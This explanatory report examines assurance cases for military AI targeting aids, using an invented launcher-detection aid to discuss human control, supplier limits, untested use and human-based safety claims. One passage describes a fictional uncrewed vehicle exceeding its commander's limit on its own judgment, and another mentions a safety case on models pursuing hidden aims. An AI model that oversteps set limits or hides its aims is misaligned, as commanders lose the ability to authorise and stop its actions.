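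The best-known term for the authority a commander should have is meaningful human control, a phrase popularised by the campaign organisation Article 36. *Meaningful Human Command* draws on two earlier reviews to list four elements common to the term's many definitions. The first is training and clear information for operators, and the second is a way for them to intervene, with enough time to use it. The third is a predictable and reliable system, and the fourth is a framework of accountability that covers the system's whole life. The commander with 55 seconds has too little time to intervene, so the second element is missing even if the other three are present.

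Critics consider the phrase too vague for law or policy, and the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording does not settle how much control is enough, but allowing for context makes it easier to ask for different evidence for a missile defence system than for a planning tool.

Boardman and McNeish of Dstl make the idea more testable in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. They build on research by a NATO group and use six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree, so a commander can have plenty of one and hardly any of another.

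The NATO group turned these dimensions into example requirements for a developer. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project replaces the bracketed text with its own value and tests it, usually with users in a live or simulated setting. For the launcher aid, the team might write "three minutes per nomination at 66 nominations an hour", and would then find that one commander cannot meet it.

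Boardman and McNeish think people can exercise control before the action, by limiting where, when and how the system acts. This helps when communications fail, a threat arrives too fast for people to respond, or there are more machines than anyone can watch. Designers, testers, trainers and planners all contribute. This approach is realistic, but it can also spread control so widely that nobody could have stopped a particular strike. For example, a designer who set a sensible limit three years ago cannot assess a fuel truck the system encounters today. The case should still identify the last person who could have prevented the action, and what they knew.

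*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing control with command. It borrows from mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. The machine would take the subordinate's place, within limits that developers have tested and certified. The three main arguments for this are that an enemy can jam the link that continuous control depends on, that constant supervision gives up the speed that made the machine attractive, and that armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

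The chapter illustrates the difficulty with a fictional example. A commander tells an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through the detour and approves it.

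The chapter presents this as mission command working well. For an evacuation, it probably is, since a human driver would have done the same. But the commander did not authorise the detour before it began and only approved it afterwards. If a weapon exceeded its limits in the same way because it calculated that this served the commander's purpose, it could carry out an unauthorised strike. The commander should decide in advance whether the machine stops, goes back or carries on when it reaches a limit and cannot contact the commander. Testers can then cut the link in a trial and check that the machine follows that decision.

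The evidence that machines are ready for this role is also thin. In an earlier assessment, Robert Bunker (2020) reached mixed conclusions about whether machines could share understanding, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. *Meaningful Human Command* upgrades all four to "yes", with some qualifications, partly on the basis of its own fictional example, which illustrates the concept but isn't evidence that a real vehicle would behave that way.

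*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes four properties that build authority into the system. Contestability means that authorised people can reject an output without disrupting the work. Traceability means that they can see which model, version, data and rules produced it. Escalation automatically sends doubtful or serious cases to more senior people. Non-self-execution means that no output can directly trigger an attack or another action with serious consequences.

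These properties are easy to check. A tester can confirm in an afternoon, for example, that the launcher aid has no way to order a strike by itself. But a system can have all four properties and still leave the commander with only 55 seconds per nomination. Escalation could make the shortage of time worse. If the aid refers 20 of an hour's 66 nominations to a general, and each takes five minutes, the general needs 100 minutes to review them. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results, so a team that adopts it still has to test the people who use it.

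The main disagreement is about whether a decision made in advance is enough. Non-self-execution requires a person to approve each serious action, while the command model lets one order cover many actions. Whether an advance decision is enough depends largely on how long the order lasts and how quickly the situation can change. Little is likely to change if an order covers an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. But if an order covers a province for a week, an evacuation could start on the second day, and the order would not account for it.

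### Limits that come from the supplier

A commander can also lose options through a supplier's decisions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* identifies five ways this can happen. A supplier can write limits into the model or its terms of use, change the model's behaviour in an update, withdraw the service, or leave customers unable to tell why the model refused a request. Users may also gradually adapt their expectations to what the product allows.

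A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, made such limits public in 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk.

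In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic, which he leads, had supplied its models to the military and had never objected to a particular military operation. Anthropic also argued in that statement that the best current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In a later statement, Anthropic said that operational decisions were the military's role and that its own exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

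Notebookcheck quotes the Pentagon's position that it must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary.

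The legal position is unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court had struck down a parallel designation in August as retaliation for Anthropic's public comments. It adds that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the appeals court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Seventeen former officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the designation would discourage safeguards. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's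 Case Next?*, 2026).

If the launcher aid uses a commercial language model to summarise the evidence for each nomination, a commander could lose the summaries because the supplier's terms exclude the task or because the government has removed the supplier. The assurance case does not have to settle which of them was right, but the commander should know beforehand which uses the terms exclude, whether the screen will show a refusal, and what staff will do without the model.

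*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends making models replaceable, so the mission can continue if one supplier drops out. This would protect the commander's options, but trial results from the old model may not hold for a new one. The team should therefore run a trial with the replacement before anyone needs it, or have staff regularly practise working without AI.

### Orders to use the system outside the tested envelope

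A commander may lawfully order staff to use a system in conditions where nobody has tested it. If testers tried the launcher aid only over desert, a commander whose base is under missile attack in snowy hills might still reasonably decide that using it there is better than having no aid. An assurance case cannot forbid this, and a case that ignores the possibility will be useless when the commander most needs it.

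The commander first needs to know that the order goes outside the envelope. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues for accrediting models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general. If a model is accredited for "vehicles in open desert, by day", staff can see immediately that the accreditation doesn't cover snow, which a general approval would not show them.

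The summary for the commander should fit on a page. It should list what has changed (snow, trees and analysts with no winter training), what the nearest evidence suggests, and which safeguards no longer have any supporting evidence. The trial that showed how well analysts reject wrong flags used trucks in the desert, so its result may not hold in these conditions. The summary should also include possible restrictions, such as using flags only to decide where to send a drone, and explain how staff would manage without the aid.

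Staff can estimate the aid's false-alarm rate in snow with a quick check on site. Suppose they run it on 100 vehicles in the snow that they know are not launchers, and it flags 12. The true false-alarm rate is then probably between about 6% and 20%, compared with 4% in the desert. A survey of 1,000 vehicles could produce between 60 and 190 false flags. If hurried analysts still accept 60% of them, they will make between 36 and 114 wrong nominations.

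In the earlier invented example, hurried analysts without the aid wrongly nominated 30 vehicles and found 25 of the 50 launchers. So the aid would probably produce more wrong nominations in the snow than they did, and nobody yet knows how many more launchers it would find. The commander might use it to direct drones but not to choose targets. This comparison is a much better basis for a decision than a warning that the conditions are "outside the validated envelope".

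A developer could avoid the problem by making the aid switch itself off when it detects snow, but that would take the choice away from the commander. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* acknowledges that shutting down may be safer than carrying on, but calls doing so brittle if there is no viable replacement. For an advisory tool, a prominent warning and a deliberate override seem better. An automatic shutdown is easier to justify for a weapon that acts by itself, because there may be no time to correct a mistake.

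Boardman and McNeish say that reassessing control quickly in theatre will be difficult but necessary. They do not say who owns the risk in the meantime. It is most reasonable for the commander who gives the order to own it, provided that they had the page in front of them and the authority to accept a risk of that size. The risk owner accepted the remaining risk only for the desert, so that acceptance does not cover the snow. The record should include the commander's name, the reason and the time when the permission ends.

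The transfer of risk has limits. If the unit was always going to deploy in winter and nobody paid for a winter trial, the risk owner should not escape responsibility by defining the operating envelope narrowly. Nor should the risk owner escape it if the warning was on page 140 of a manual. By the third or fourth order to use the system in snow, such use is no longer an exception, and the risk owner should test the system in those conditions or withdraw it from that use. A superior who orders both the mission and the use of the tool owns the risk instead of the commander below them. Nobody can accept the risk on behalf of civilians in the area, whom the law of armed conflict still protects.

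### Speed and blame

Some defences would fail if a person had to approve each shot. A ship with 30 seconds to stop a missile has no time for a three-minute check, and a commander who insisted on one would endanger the crew. Boardman and McNeish accept that the required response may be too fast for live supervision, for example in defence against close threats.

In such cases the commander can approve the defence beforehand, and the five conditions apply to that decision. The commander needs information about who else is in the area, time to choose the limits, another mode to select, a quick way to switch the system off, and a record of the order. The commander also needs to revisit the order when the situation changes. For Patriot in 2003, the important claim would have been that someone reviews the automatic mode as the threat changes.

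This answer works less well where the commander cannot foresee what will happen. Shinghal opposes letting even a 90% accurate system make lethal decisions automatically, because the remaining 10% is too dangerous. That argument is persuasive for strikes on land, where civilians can move into the area after the order, but less so for a ship alone at sea with a missile approaching, where waiting may be more dangerous than a false alarm. The enemy also sets the pace of only some decisions. The commander who receives 66 nominations an hour may be able to slow down, and the case should explain why they don't.

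The other worry is that the approval exists mainly so that there is someone to blame. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as a car's bodywork absorbs a crash. Boardman and McNeish describe a similar danger, "nominal human control", where people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and have little or no power over the result.

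Commanders may expect blame whichever way they decide. Shinghal points out that a commander who does not act on the AI's advice may face questions about the missed opportunity, while one who acts and is wrong remains morally responsible for the deaths. If commanders think that refusing will damage their careers, their formal option to refuse is not a real one. The team can check for this by interviewing commanders in confidence and finding out what happened to those who refused or delayed.

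*Meaningful Human Command* argues that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's use. This is true, but the wrong person may still be blamed. If a senior officer set a rate of 66 approvals an hour and assigned them all to one commander, the senior officer made the decision that mattered most. A good record would show that decision, which an investigation would miss if it stopped at the commander's signature.

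An approval that fails the five conditions should not count as a safeguard in the case. It can be worse than no approval, because analysts may check less carefully if they expect the commander to catch their mistakes, while the commander assumes the analysts have already checked. The team should either give the commander enough time and help or remove the approval from the argument and recalculate the risk without it. In the launcher example, removing the approval means telling the risk owner to expect all 23 wrong nominations to get through. Courts and military law will still decide who is legally responsible, and this may be the commander even if their approval doesn't count as a safeguard.

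## What does a complete assurance case contain?

A complete assurance case contains a supported claim for everything that has to be true for the system to be safe and effective, including what people have to do. A team could test the launcher aid's model, run a trial with analysts and hold an exercise for commanders, and get three good reports that describe different versions of the aid, different workloads or different units. The team has to combine the reports into one argument, and should find such mismatches while writing it.

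The top-level claim can follow the wording that Kapusta and colleagues proposed for American defence systems, which covers both intended outcomes and unacceptable risks. For the launcher aid, the team might claim that a unit working in open desert will nominate at least 42 of every 50 launchers and no more than 5 of the other 950 vehicles, and that a commander with real authority will decide what happens to each nominated vehicle. These limits are invented for illustration.

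### Six claims under the top claim

Six narrower claims can support this one, about the model, the operators, their reliance on the aid, the commanders, the unit and the monitoring. This arrangement is not a published standard, and the case would also need to cover law, cyber security and hardware. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Strongest defeater | Result that would sink it |
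|---|---|---|---|
| Model: in open desert, the aid flags about 90% of launchers and about 4% of other vehicles | Tests on recent images of the area, with launchers as rare as they are in service | The enemy has changed its vehicles, nets or decoys since the tests | In a spot check, the aid flags 12 of 100 vehicles known not to be launchers |
| Operators: at two minutes per flag, on any shift, analysts accept at least 95% of true flags and no more than 13% of wrong ones | A trial with serving analysts and the aid's own mistakes | Wrong flags were more common or more obvious in the trial than in service | Ten analysts accept 30 of 300 wrong flags |
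| Reliance: analysts stay within both limits wherever the aid is less reliable, and after months of use | Separate trial results for each condition, with a repeat after six months | A long run of correct flags has made analysts careless | Analysts accept about the same share of flags on clear images, where six in ten are right, as on hazy ones, where three in ten are |
| Commanders: they have the information, time, alternatives and power to refuse or stop any strike | A full-speed exercise in which the facts about some targets change | Nominations arrive in bursts that leave seconds for each | Commanders approve strikes equally often with and without a report of families beside the target |
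| Unit: each shift has two trained analysts, an officer free to approve strikes and a working radar feed, and follows the procedures used in the trials | Rosters, training records, equipment logs and unannounced visits | Rosters show the plan, not what happens on a busy night | On three of ten visits, one analyst is working alone |
| Monitoring: the organisation will notice if any other claim stops being true, and will restrict or stop use in time | A drill with a hidden fault, and a named person with authority to stop use | The supplier changes the model without telling the unit | Staff take a month to notice the hidden fault |

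A trial result can leave a claim unsupported without proving it false. If ten analysts accept 30 of 300 wrong flags, their 10% rate is below the 13% limit, but a trial of that size supports the claim only if they accept about 18 or fewer. With 30, the team needs a bigger trial, a better design or a looser limit that the risk owner will agree to.

The operator and reliance claims are different, because an average can satisfy the operator claim and hide a failure of the reliance claim. Suppose analysts accept 5% of wrong flags on clear images and 35% on hazy ones, and a quarter of the wrong flags are on hazy images. The average is 12.5%, just inside the limit, but the analysts are checking worst on hazy images, where the aid is least reliable.

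Training certificates belong under the unit claim, because they are good evidence that an analyst took the same course as the people in the trial.

The top-level claim depends on all six claims, so the case can be weak even if the report supporting each one is fairly convincing. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) explains that a claim resting on several subclaims is true only if all of them are true, and that assumptions are little different from other subclaims in this respect. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the six and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be only 53% confident that all six are true (0.9 to the power of 6). The figure could be as high as 90% if the claims would all fail together, or as low as 40% if no two could fail together.

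The monitoring claim is especially important for software. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) says that armed forces buy platforms over decades, but their software and AI models must change within days or hours. If a supplier updates the launcher aid every week and a trial of analysts takes a month, the trial results will always describe an old version. The unit may not even know about the change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. The monitoring claim should therefore include a rule that nobody installs an update until a named person has decided which of the other claims it affects.

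### Recording the reasons for doubt

A defeater should be specific enough to check. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind "unless" there is unexpected turbulence higher up. "People make mistakes" doesn't help the launcher aid's team, because it is true of every system. "Analysts reject wrong flags unless the vehicle is a fuel truck under a net" is much better, because the team knows which images to put in the next trial.

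Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording a defeater, which they organise by who, what, when, where, why and how. A card for the netted trucks might contain the following invented entries:

- Who: an analyst with four years' experience raised the problem.
- What: analysts mistake netted fuel trucks for launchers when the aid flags them.
- When: it came up in the trial of version 3.
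- Where: it affects only vehicles under nets.
- Why: a strike on a truck could kill the driver.
- How: the radar image now opens automatically, which cut acceptance of these wrong flags from 60% to 20%.

The rate has fallen to 20% but is still above the limit of 13%, so the reliance claim fails for netted vehicles. The team could send these flags to a second analyst and test whether that works, or stop the aid from flagging netted vehicles at all. Without the card, a later reader might learn only that the team had "addressed" the issue. Gohar and colleagues also want the card to record what risk remains and what would reopen the question, such as a new model or a change to the radar display.

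They recommend keeping objections that the team rejected, along with the reasons. This is sensible because a rejected objection can become valid when conditions change. For example, a team preparing for the desert could reasonably dismiss the objection that its analysts have never seen vehicles in snow, but someone should be able to find that objection if the unit later moves to a snowy region.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two example systems and left user studies for later, so nobody knows yet whether teams that use the cards find more problems than teams that don't. A team could also still fill in ten easy cards and avoid the difficult one.

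### How one claim can undermine another

The claims depend on each other, and a team can show this by ordering them. Rushby suggests interpreting each subclaim assuming the earlier ones are true. The operator claim then means that analysts reject wrong flags from the specific model described in the model claim, so a trial with an older model does not support it.

Improving the model can make the operator claim fail. Suppose 20 of the aid's 38 wrong flags are obvious mistakes, such as buses, and the other 18 are trucks that look like launchers. Analysts accept 1 of the obvious mistakes and 4 of the trucks, or 5 of 38 (13%). If the developer then eliminates the obvious mistakes and analysts work as before, they still accept 4 of the remaining 18 wrong flags (22%). The operator claim now fails, although wrong nominations have fallen from 5 to 4.

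Here the team should keep the better model and change the percentage. But the analysts may become less careful, because they no longer see the silly mistakes that reminded them the aid could be wrong. If they accept 8 of the 18 trucks, wrong nominations rise to 8, which is over the limit of 5.

Readers of separate reports would miss this. The technical report would show 18 wrong flags instead of 38, and the old trial report would still show that analysts accept 13% of them. Multiplying the two gives about 2 wrong nominations, roughly a quarter of the real number. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes this problem under "human-system dependence". It occurs when people rely so much on automated protection that they no longer reliably perform the actions the safety case credits to them.

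A faster tempo can undermine the operator and commander claims at the same time. Suppose the trials assumed 400 vehicles an hour. At that rate, the aid raises about 33 flags an hour, and two analysts who spend two minutes on each flag can review them in just over half an hour. They nominate about 19 vehicles. An officer who spends three minutes on each vehicle needs 57 minutes, so one officer is just enough.

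Headquarters then triples the rate to 1,200 vehicles an hour, which leaves the analysts 72 seconds for each flag. If they now accept 60% of the wrong flags, as in the earlier example of hurried analysts, they nominate about 79 vehicles, and the officer has 46 seconds for each. The officer's workload more than quadruples, rather than tripling, because the analysts also pass on a larger share of the wrong flags. A planner who used the acceptance rates from the original trial would have predicted only 57 nominations. The case could prevent this by limiting the tempo in the system's defined scope, for example to 400 vehicles an hour for each officer who can approve strikes.

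Analysts' reliance on an aid can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose an update sorts the queue so that the flags with the highest confidence come first. In the developer's tests, the aid draws the same boxes as before, so the team treats the update as cosmetic. But an analyst now starts the shift with an hour of mostly correct flags, and reaches the doubtful ones when tired and used to clicking "accept". This may make no difference. A small trial could settle it, but only if somebody realises that the earlier evidence about how analysts use the aid may no longer apply under the new sorting order.

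Some claims depend on each other, since analysts and commanders may each count on the other to check carefully. If the operator claim assumes an attentive commander and the commander claim assumes careful analysts, neither claim has independent support. Rushby's ordering rule is meant to avoid this circularity. In practice, the team could test the analysts while they believe that a commander will check their work, then test commanders on the nominations those analysts passed.

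A case that relies on several human checks should also limit the total credit it gives them. Suppose analysts accept 13% of wrong flags, a supervisor misses 30% of those, and the commander misses 20% of the rest. If their errors were independent, less than 1% of wrong flags would get past all three. But all three people may be exhausted on the same night and under pressure from the same general. The nuclear guide says the combined claim should be limited for this reason. ONR also notes that when the calculated error rate is very low, errors that nobody predicted could be the main danger.

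Rushby stresses that the people who define a subclaim and the people who use it must understand it in the same way. Suppose the enemy puts out inflatable decoy launchers. The testers may count the model as correct when it flags a decoy, because it looks like a launcher, while the commander counts a strike on one as a wasted missile. The testers' and commander's reports could both be accurate, but nobody can combine them in the assurance case until the teams agree on what "launcher" means.

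### What earlier argument patterns leave out

An argument pattern is a reusable template for an assurance case. Several published patterns address human factors, but each covers only part of what the launcher aid needs.

*The Use of Goal Structuring Notation* (Rich, Blanchard and McCloskey, 2007) maps human factors arguments onto a generic GSN diagram. It notes that human factors issues can be spread widely through a system, so it is useful to show the connections in one drawing. The diagram was meant to capture the relationships between equipment and operators, and the risks to personnel. The operator and reliance claims would fit well there. But that scope leaves out a commander in another building, who is not the operator, and the driver of a fuel truck, who is not among the personnel. The paper also predates today's image-recognition models, whose mistakes can change every time the developer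 retrains them.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a pattern called PRAISE, which considers everyone a system affects. Its main claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, meaning that no one affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The supporting arguments concern benefits, unjustified harm, human autonomy and whether all of these are distributed fairly across different groups. The worked example is an imaginary driverless taxi service.

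PRAISE includes a separate claim about physical control, for example that somebody near a faulty taxi can stop it or get out of its way. Porter and colleagues write that this claim would need support from narrower claims about time, knowledge, skills and accessible controls, but they leave those out of the diagram. For a commander with 46 seconds per nomination, those narrower claims are the most important part. They also leave responsibility to a separate argument, so the pattern does not establish who is responsible for a wrong strike.

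PRAISE is also hard to use for targeting because it requires that no group bear risk from a system without receiving some benefit or compensation. Its working assumption is that a system which can't meet this condition is not ethically acceptable. The launcher aid puts a civilian truck driver near an enemy launcher at risk of a missile strike and gives the driver nothing in return, so on a strict reading no targeting aid could meet the condition. That may be a fair moral judgement, but the law of armed conflict allows some incidental harm to civilians, so a risk owner who works under that law needs a different standard. The team can still borrow the practice of listing everyone affected, including those on the other side.

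*Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Royal Navy safety case consists of two statements, one certifying that equipment is "safe to operate" and the other declaring that trained people will "operate safely". Their earlier conference paper, *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compares the pair to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence. As a weapon becomes more autonomous, the two statements begin to overlap, because the equipment now makes decisions that used to belong to a trained person. Spayne and colleagues propose a third statement for the overlap, "safe to operate itself safely". The Navy would at first give a system only interim accreditation, then monitor it in service and grant full accreditation after consistently safe performance.

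This explains well why evidence about machines and evidence about people end up in different files, since different authorities are responsible for each. But in Spayne and colleagues' account, the overlap grows with autonomy. The launcher aid has very little autonomy because a person decides on every flag, yet the analysts' error rate still depends on which mistakes the aid makes. Spayne and colleagues expect the two authorities to work more closely on partly automated systems, but the new certification is for highly autonomous ones. It is also unfinished, and Cranfield University's *Safe to Operate Itself Safely* describes the framework as still being tested in workshops.

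The newest work is mostly about AI in general. Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases and offer reusable patterns, including one for systems that keep changing. The patterns would help with the model and monitoring claims. The categories describe types of reasoning, such as comparison with a baseline, and types of evidence, such as empirical results or expert opinion. A trial with analysts would count as empirical evidence, but a team could fill in the categories without considering one.

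In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise recent safety cases for the most advanced AI models for concentrating on tests at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. They also suggest that the organisation around a system may matter more as the system becomes more capable. This supports separate claims for the unit and the monitoring. Their worked example concerns dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour in a model, so it is less useful for the everyday problem of a tired analyst.

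Civilian safety cases can also leave human review undefined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes objections to a Google DeepMind safety case about whether a model can pursue hidden aims. One objection was that the company relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what it consisted of in practice. The AI might produce more than people could realistically review, and the reviewers would be subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. The context box that reads "a trained analyst reviews every flag" is underspecified in the same way.

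### A test of completeness

A team could follow any of these patterns and still leave out a person the technical argument depends on. Teams would avoid most such omissions if they had to include every human action the technical argument relies on as a claim with its own evidence.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already calls, in its principles, for analysis of all human actions and administrative controls that are necessary for safety. The nuclear industry commonly calls these "human-based safety claims", and ONR considers a claim substantiated when evidence shows that the action is feasible and sufficiently reliable. A nuclear safety case can rely on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, adequate information, suitable training and, at existing plants, written procedures.

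To apply the rule to the launcher aid, the team can go through the technical argument line by line and ask what would happen if each person involved did nothing or did the job wrong. If analysts rejected no flags, there would be 38 wrong nominations instead of 5, so the case needs a claim about their review. The case can leave out an action such as recording the time of a tea break, because nothing would change if an analyst forgot to do it.

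The exercise also shows that the six claims are not enough. Even the model claim depends on human work, because people labelled the test images. If they had labelled 20 fuel trucks as launchers, the test would have counted the aid as correct for flagging them. People also have to load the right version of the model before each shift and check that the database entry for a site is current. Nobody seems to have made that last check at Minab. Labelling needs its own claim under the model claim, and loading the model and checking the database each need one under the unit claim.

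The nuclear guide helps in looking for missing actions by separating mistakes that people make beforehand, such as faulty maintenance, from mistakes that start an accident and mistakes in responding to one. Most of the attention in military AI goes to the response, when the analyst or commander is supposed to catch an error. But if someone loaded the wrong model hours earlier, the analyst may have no way to tell. ONR also expects the search to include engineers, managers and directors who never touch the equipment. For the launcher aid, that would include the general who sets the tempo.

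Some actions affect the case without looking like safety measures. Suppose the team rates a wrong nomination as less serious because planners send the aid only over empty desert. That choice lowers the estimated risk just as a safety device would. ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) notes that a case may need to identify such actions as controls even where nobody has formally claimed them as safety measures.

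The list could go on for ever, and one way to limit it is to try first to remove the need for each action. Nuclear inspectors prefer engineered protection and expect a justification wherever a case relies on people instead. For example, the launcher aid's software could block a nomination until the analyst had opened the radar image. The case would then not need to claim that analysts remember to open the image, but it would still need to claim that they look at it properly.

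The rule is also workable on a large project. When the nuclear regulator ONR assessed the UK ABWR reactor design, an inspector examined whether a selection of its human-based safety claims was complete and how well the evidence supported them. According to a notice on Contracts Finder (2015), the British government's procurement site, ONR expected the company behind the design, Hitachi-GE, to support these claims with a logical structure of claims, arguments and evidence.

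A reactor is easier to analyse in some ways, because its controls change slowly and no enemy is using decoys to deceive its operators. In both settings, though, the team can list only the actions it knows about, so ONR wants the analysis to reflect how people actually do the work rather than how drawings and procedures describe it. Someone from the team should observe a night shift. They might find that analysts phone a sergeant who knows the area when they are unsure about a flag. If the good trial results depended on that sergeant, the case needs a claim that the sergeant will be there.

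### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The list of human actions should be complete for any system, but the amount of evidence for each action can vary. Rushby considers it reasonable to put effort into assurance in proportion to the risk. ONR expects the evidence for a human action to be proportionate to the risk reduction claimed for it. It also expects the depth of analysis to depend on factors such as the consequences of failure and how difficult, unusual and frequent the task is.

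An invented logistics planner, for example, suggests which lorries should carry which supplies. It produces 100 plans a month, 10 of which contain a mistake, and an officer who reviews them catches half the mistakes. Each of the other five usually causes a delivery to arrive a day late at a unit with three days of stock. If the officer caught nothing, ten deliveries would be late instead of five, which would be annoying but rarely dangerous. The launcher aid's analysts, by contrast, have to cut wrong nominations from 38 to 5, and any that remain could kill someone.

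| Claim | Enough for the logistics planner | Needed for the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A comparison of past plans with what happened | Fresh images of each area, including nets and decoys |
| Operators | An afternoon's test with 20 planted mistakes | A trial with serving analysts and hundreds of wrong flags |
| Reliance | A look at which mistakes officers miss | Separate results for each condition, with a repeat after months of use |
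| Commanders | A working telephone line to the convoy | A full-speed exercise that includes stop orders |
| Unit | Rosters and training records | Records and unannounced visits |
| Monitoring | A monthly count of late deliveries | Regular checks of every claim, and drills with hidden faults |

The afternoon's test is small but provides some evidence. If officers find 15 of the 20 planted mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that officers catch more than half, because officers who caught half on average would find 15 or more only about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the 20 decisions as independent, which is a rough approximation, but a more careful one would hardly be worth doing when only late deliveries are at stake.

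ONR, the British nuclear regulator, applies the same principle to realism. Inspectors expect a walk-through of the actual plant to give more confidence than a tabletop discussion, and they may want trials in a highly realistic simulation for dangerous and unfamiliar work. The launcher aid's team can't save money by calculating the analysts' error rate instead of measuring it. Research for the regulator found that standard methods for quantifying human error can perform poorly when people work with computers, so ONR puts more weight on thorough qualitative evidence.

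The amount of evidence needed should depend on the consequences of a mistake, not on the type of product. The logistics planner would need much stronger evidence if it were deciding how much blood to send to a field hospital. Even in its ordinary work, it could cause a disaster if it underestimated fuel consumption in every plan. The officer reviews plans one at a time, and each would look normal until a whole brigade ran out of fuel. A test with 20 unrelated mistakes would not show whether anyone would notice this repeated error. The launcher aid would need far less evidence if a historian were using it to count launchers in photographs from the 1991 Gulf War.

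## Who checks the case, and what keeps it valid in service?

On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe inside RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft on a mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his official inquiry, that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

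Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, reports that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. The Ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought a duct rupture on another Nimrod in 2004 should have been a wake-up call.

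A team could easily make the same assumption about people. It might take for granted that analysts will spot the launcher aid's mistakes because analysts have studied overhead images for decades, even though none of them has ever worked with the aid.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is a particular danger in assurance because the person writing the case sets out to support a claim. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) warns that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since its ultimate goal is to show that the system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

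One remedy in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top-level claim. For the launcher aid, someone would have to argue that the unit will make more than five wrong nominations per 1,000 vehicles, and would look for evidence such as the netted trucks and the analyst who always clicks "accept".

Some critics blame safety cases themselves. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave instead wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "Risk Cases". Nobody can yet settle this disagreement with data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the effectiveness of most safety activities has not been established because it is very hard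 to measure.

### Who should write the case, and who should review it?

The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, but its representatives signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave says the handover took place during a PowerPoint session. Reviewers therefore need enough time and expertise to find faults, as well as independence from the project, which is limited if their next contract depends on pleasing the project manager.

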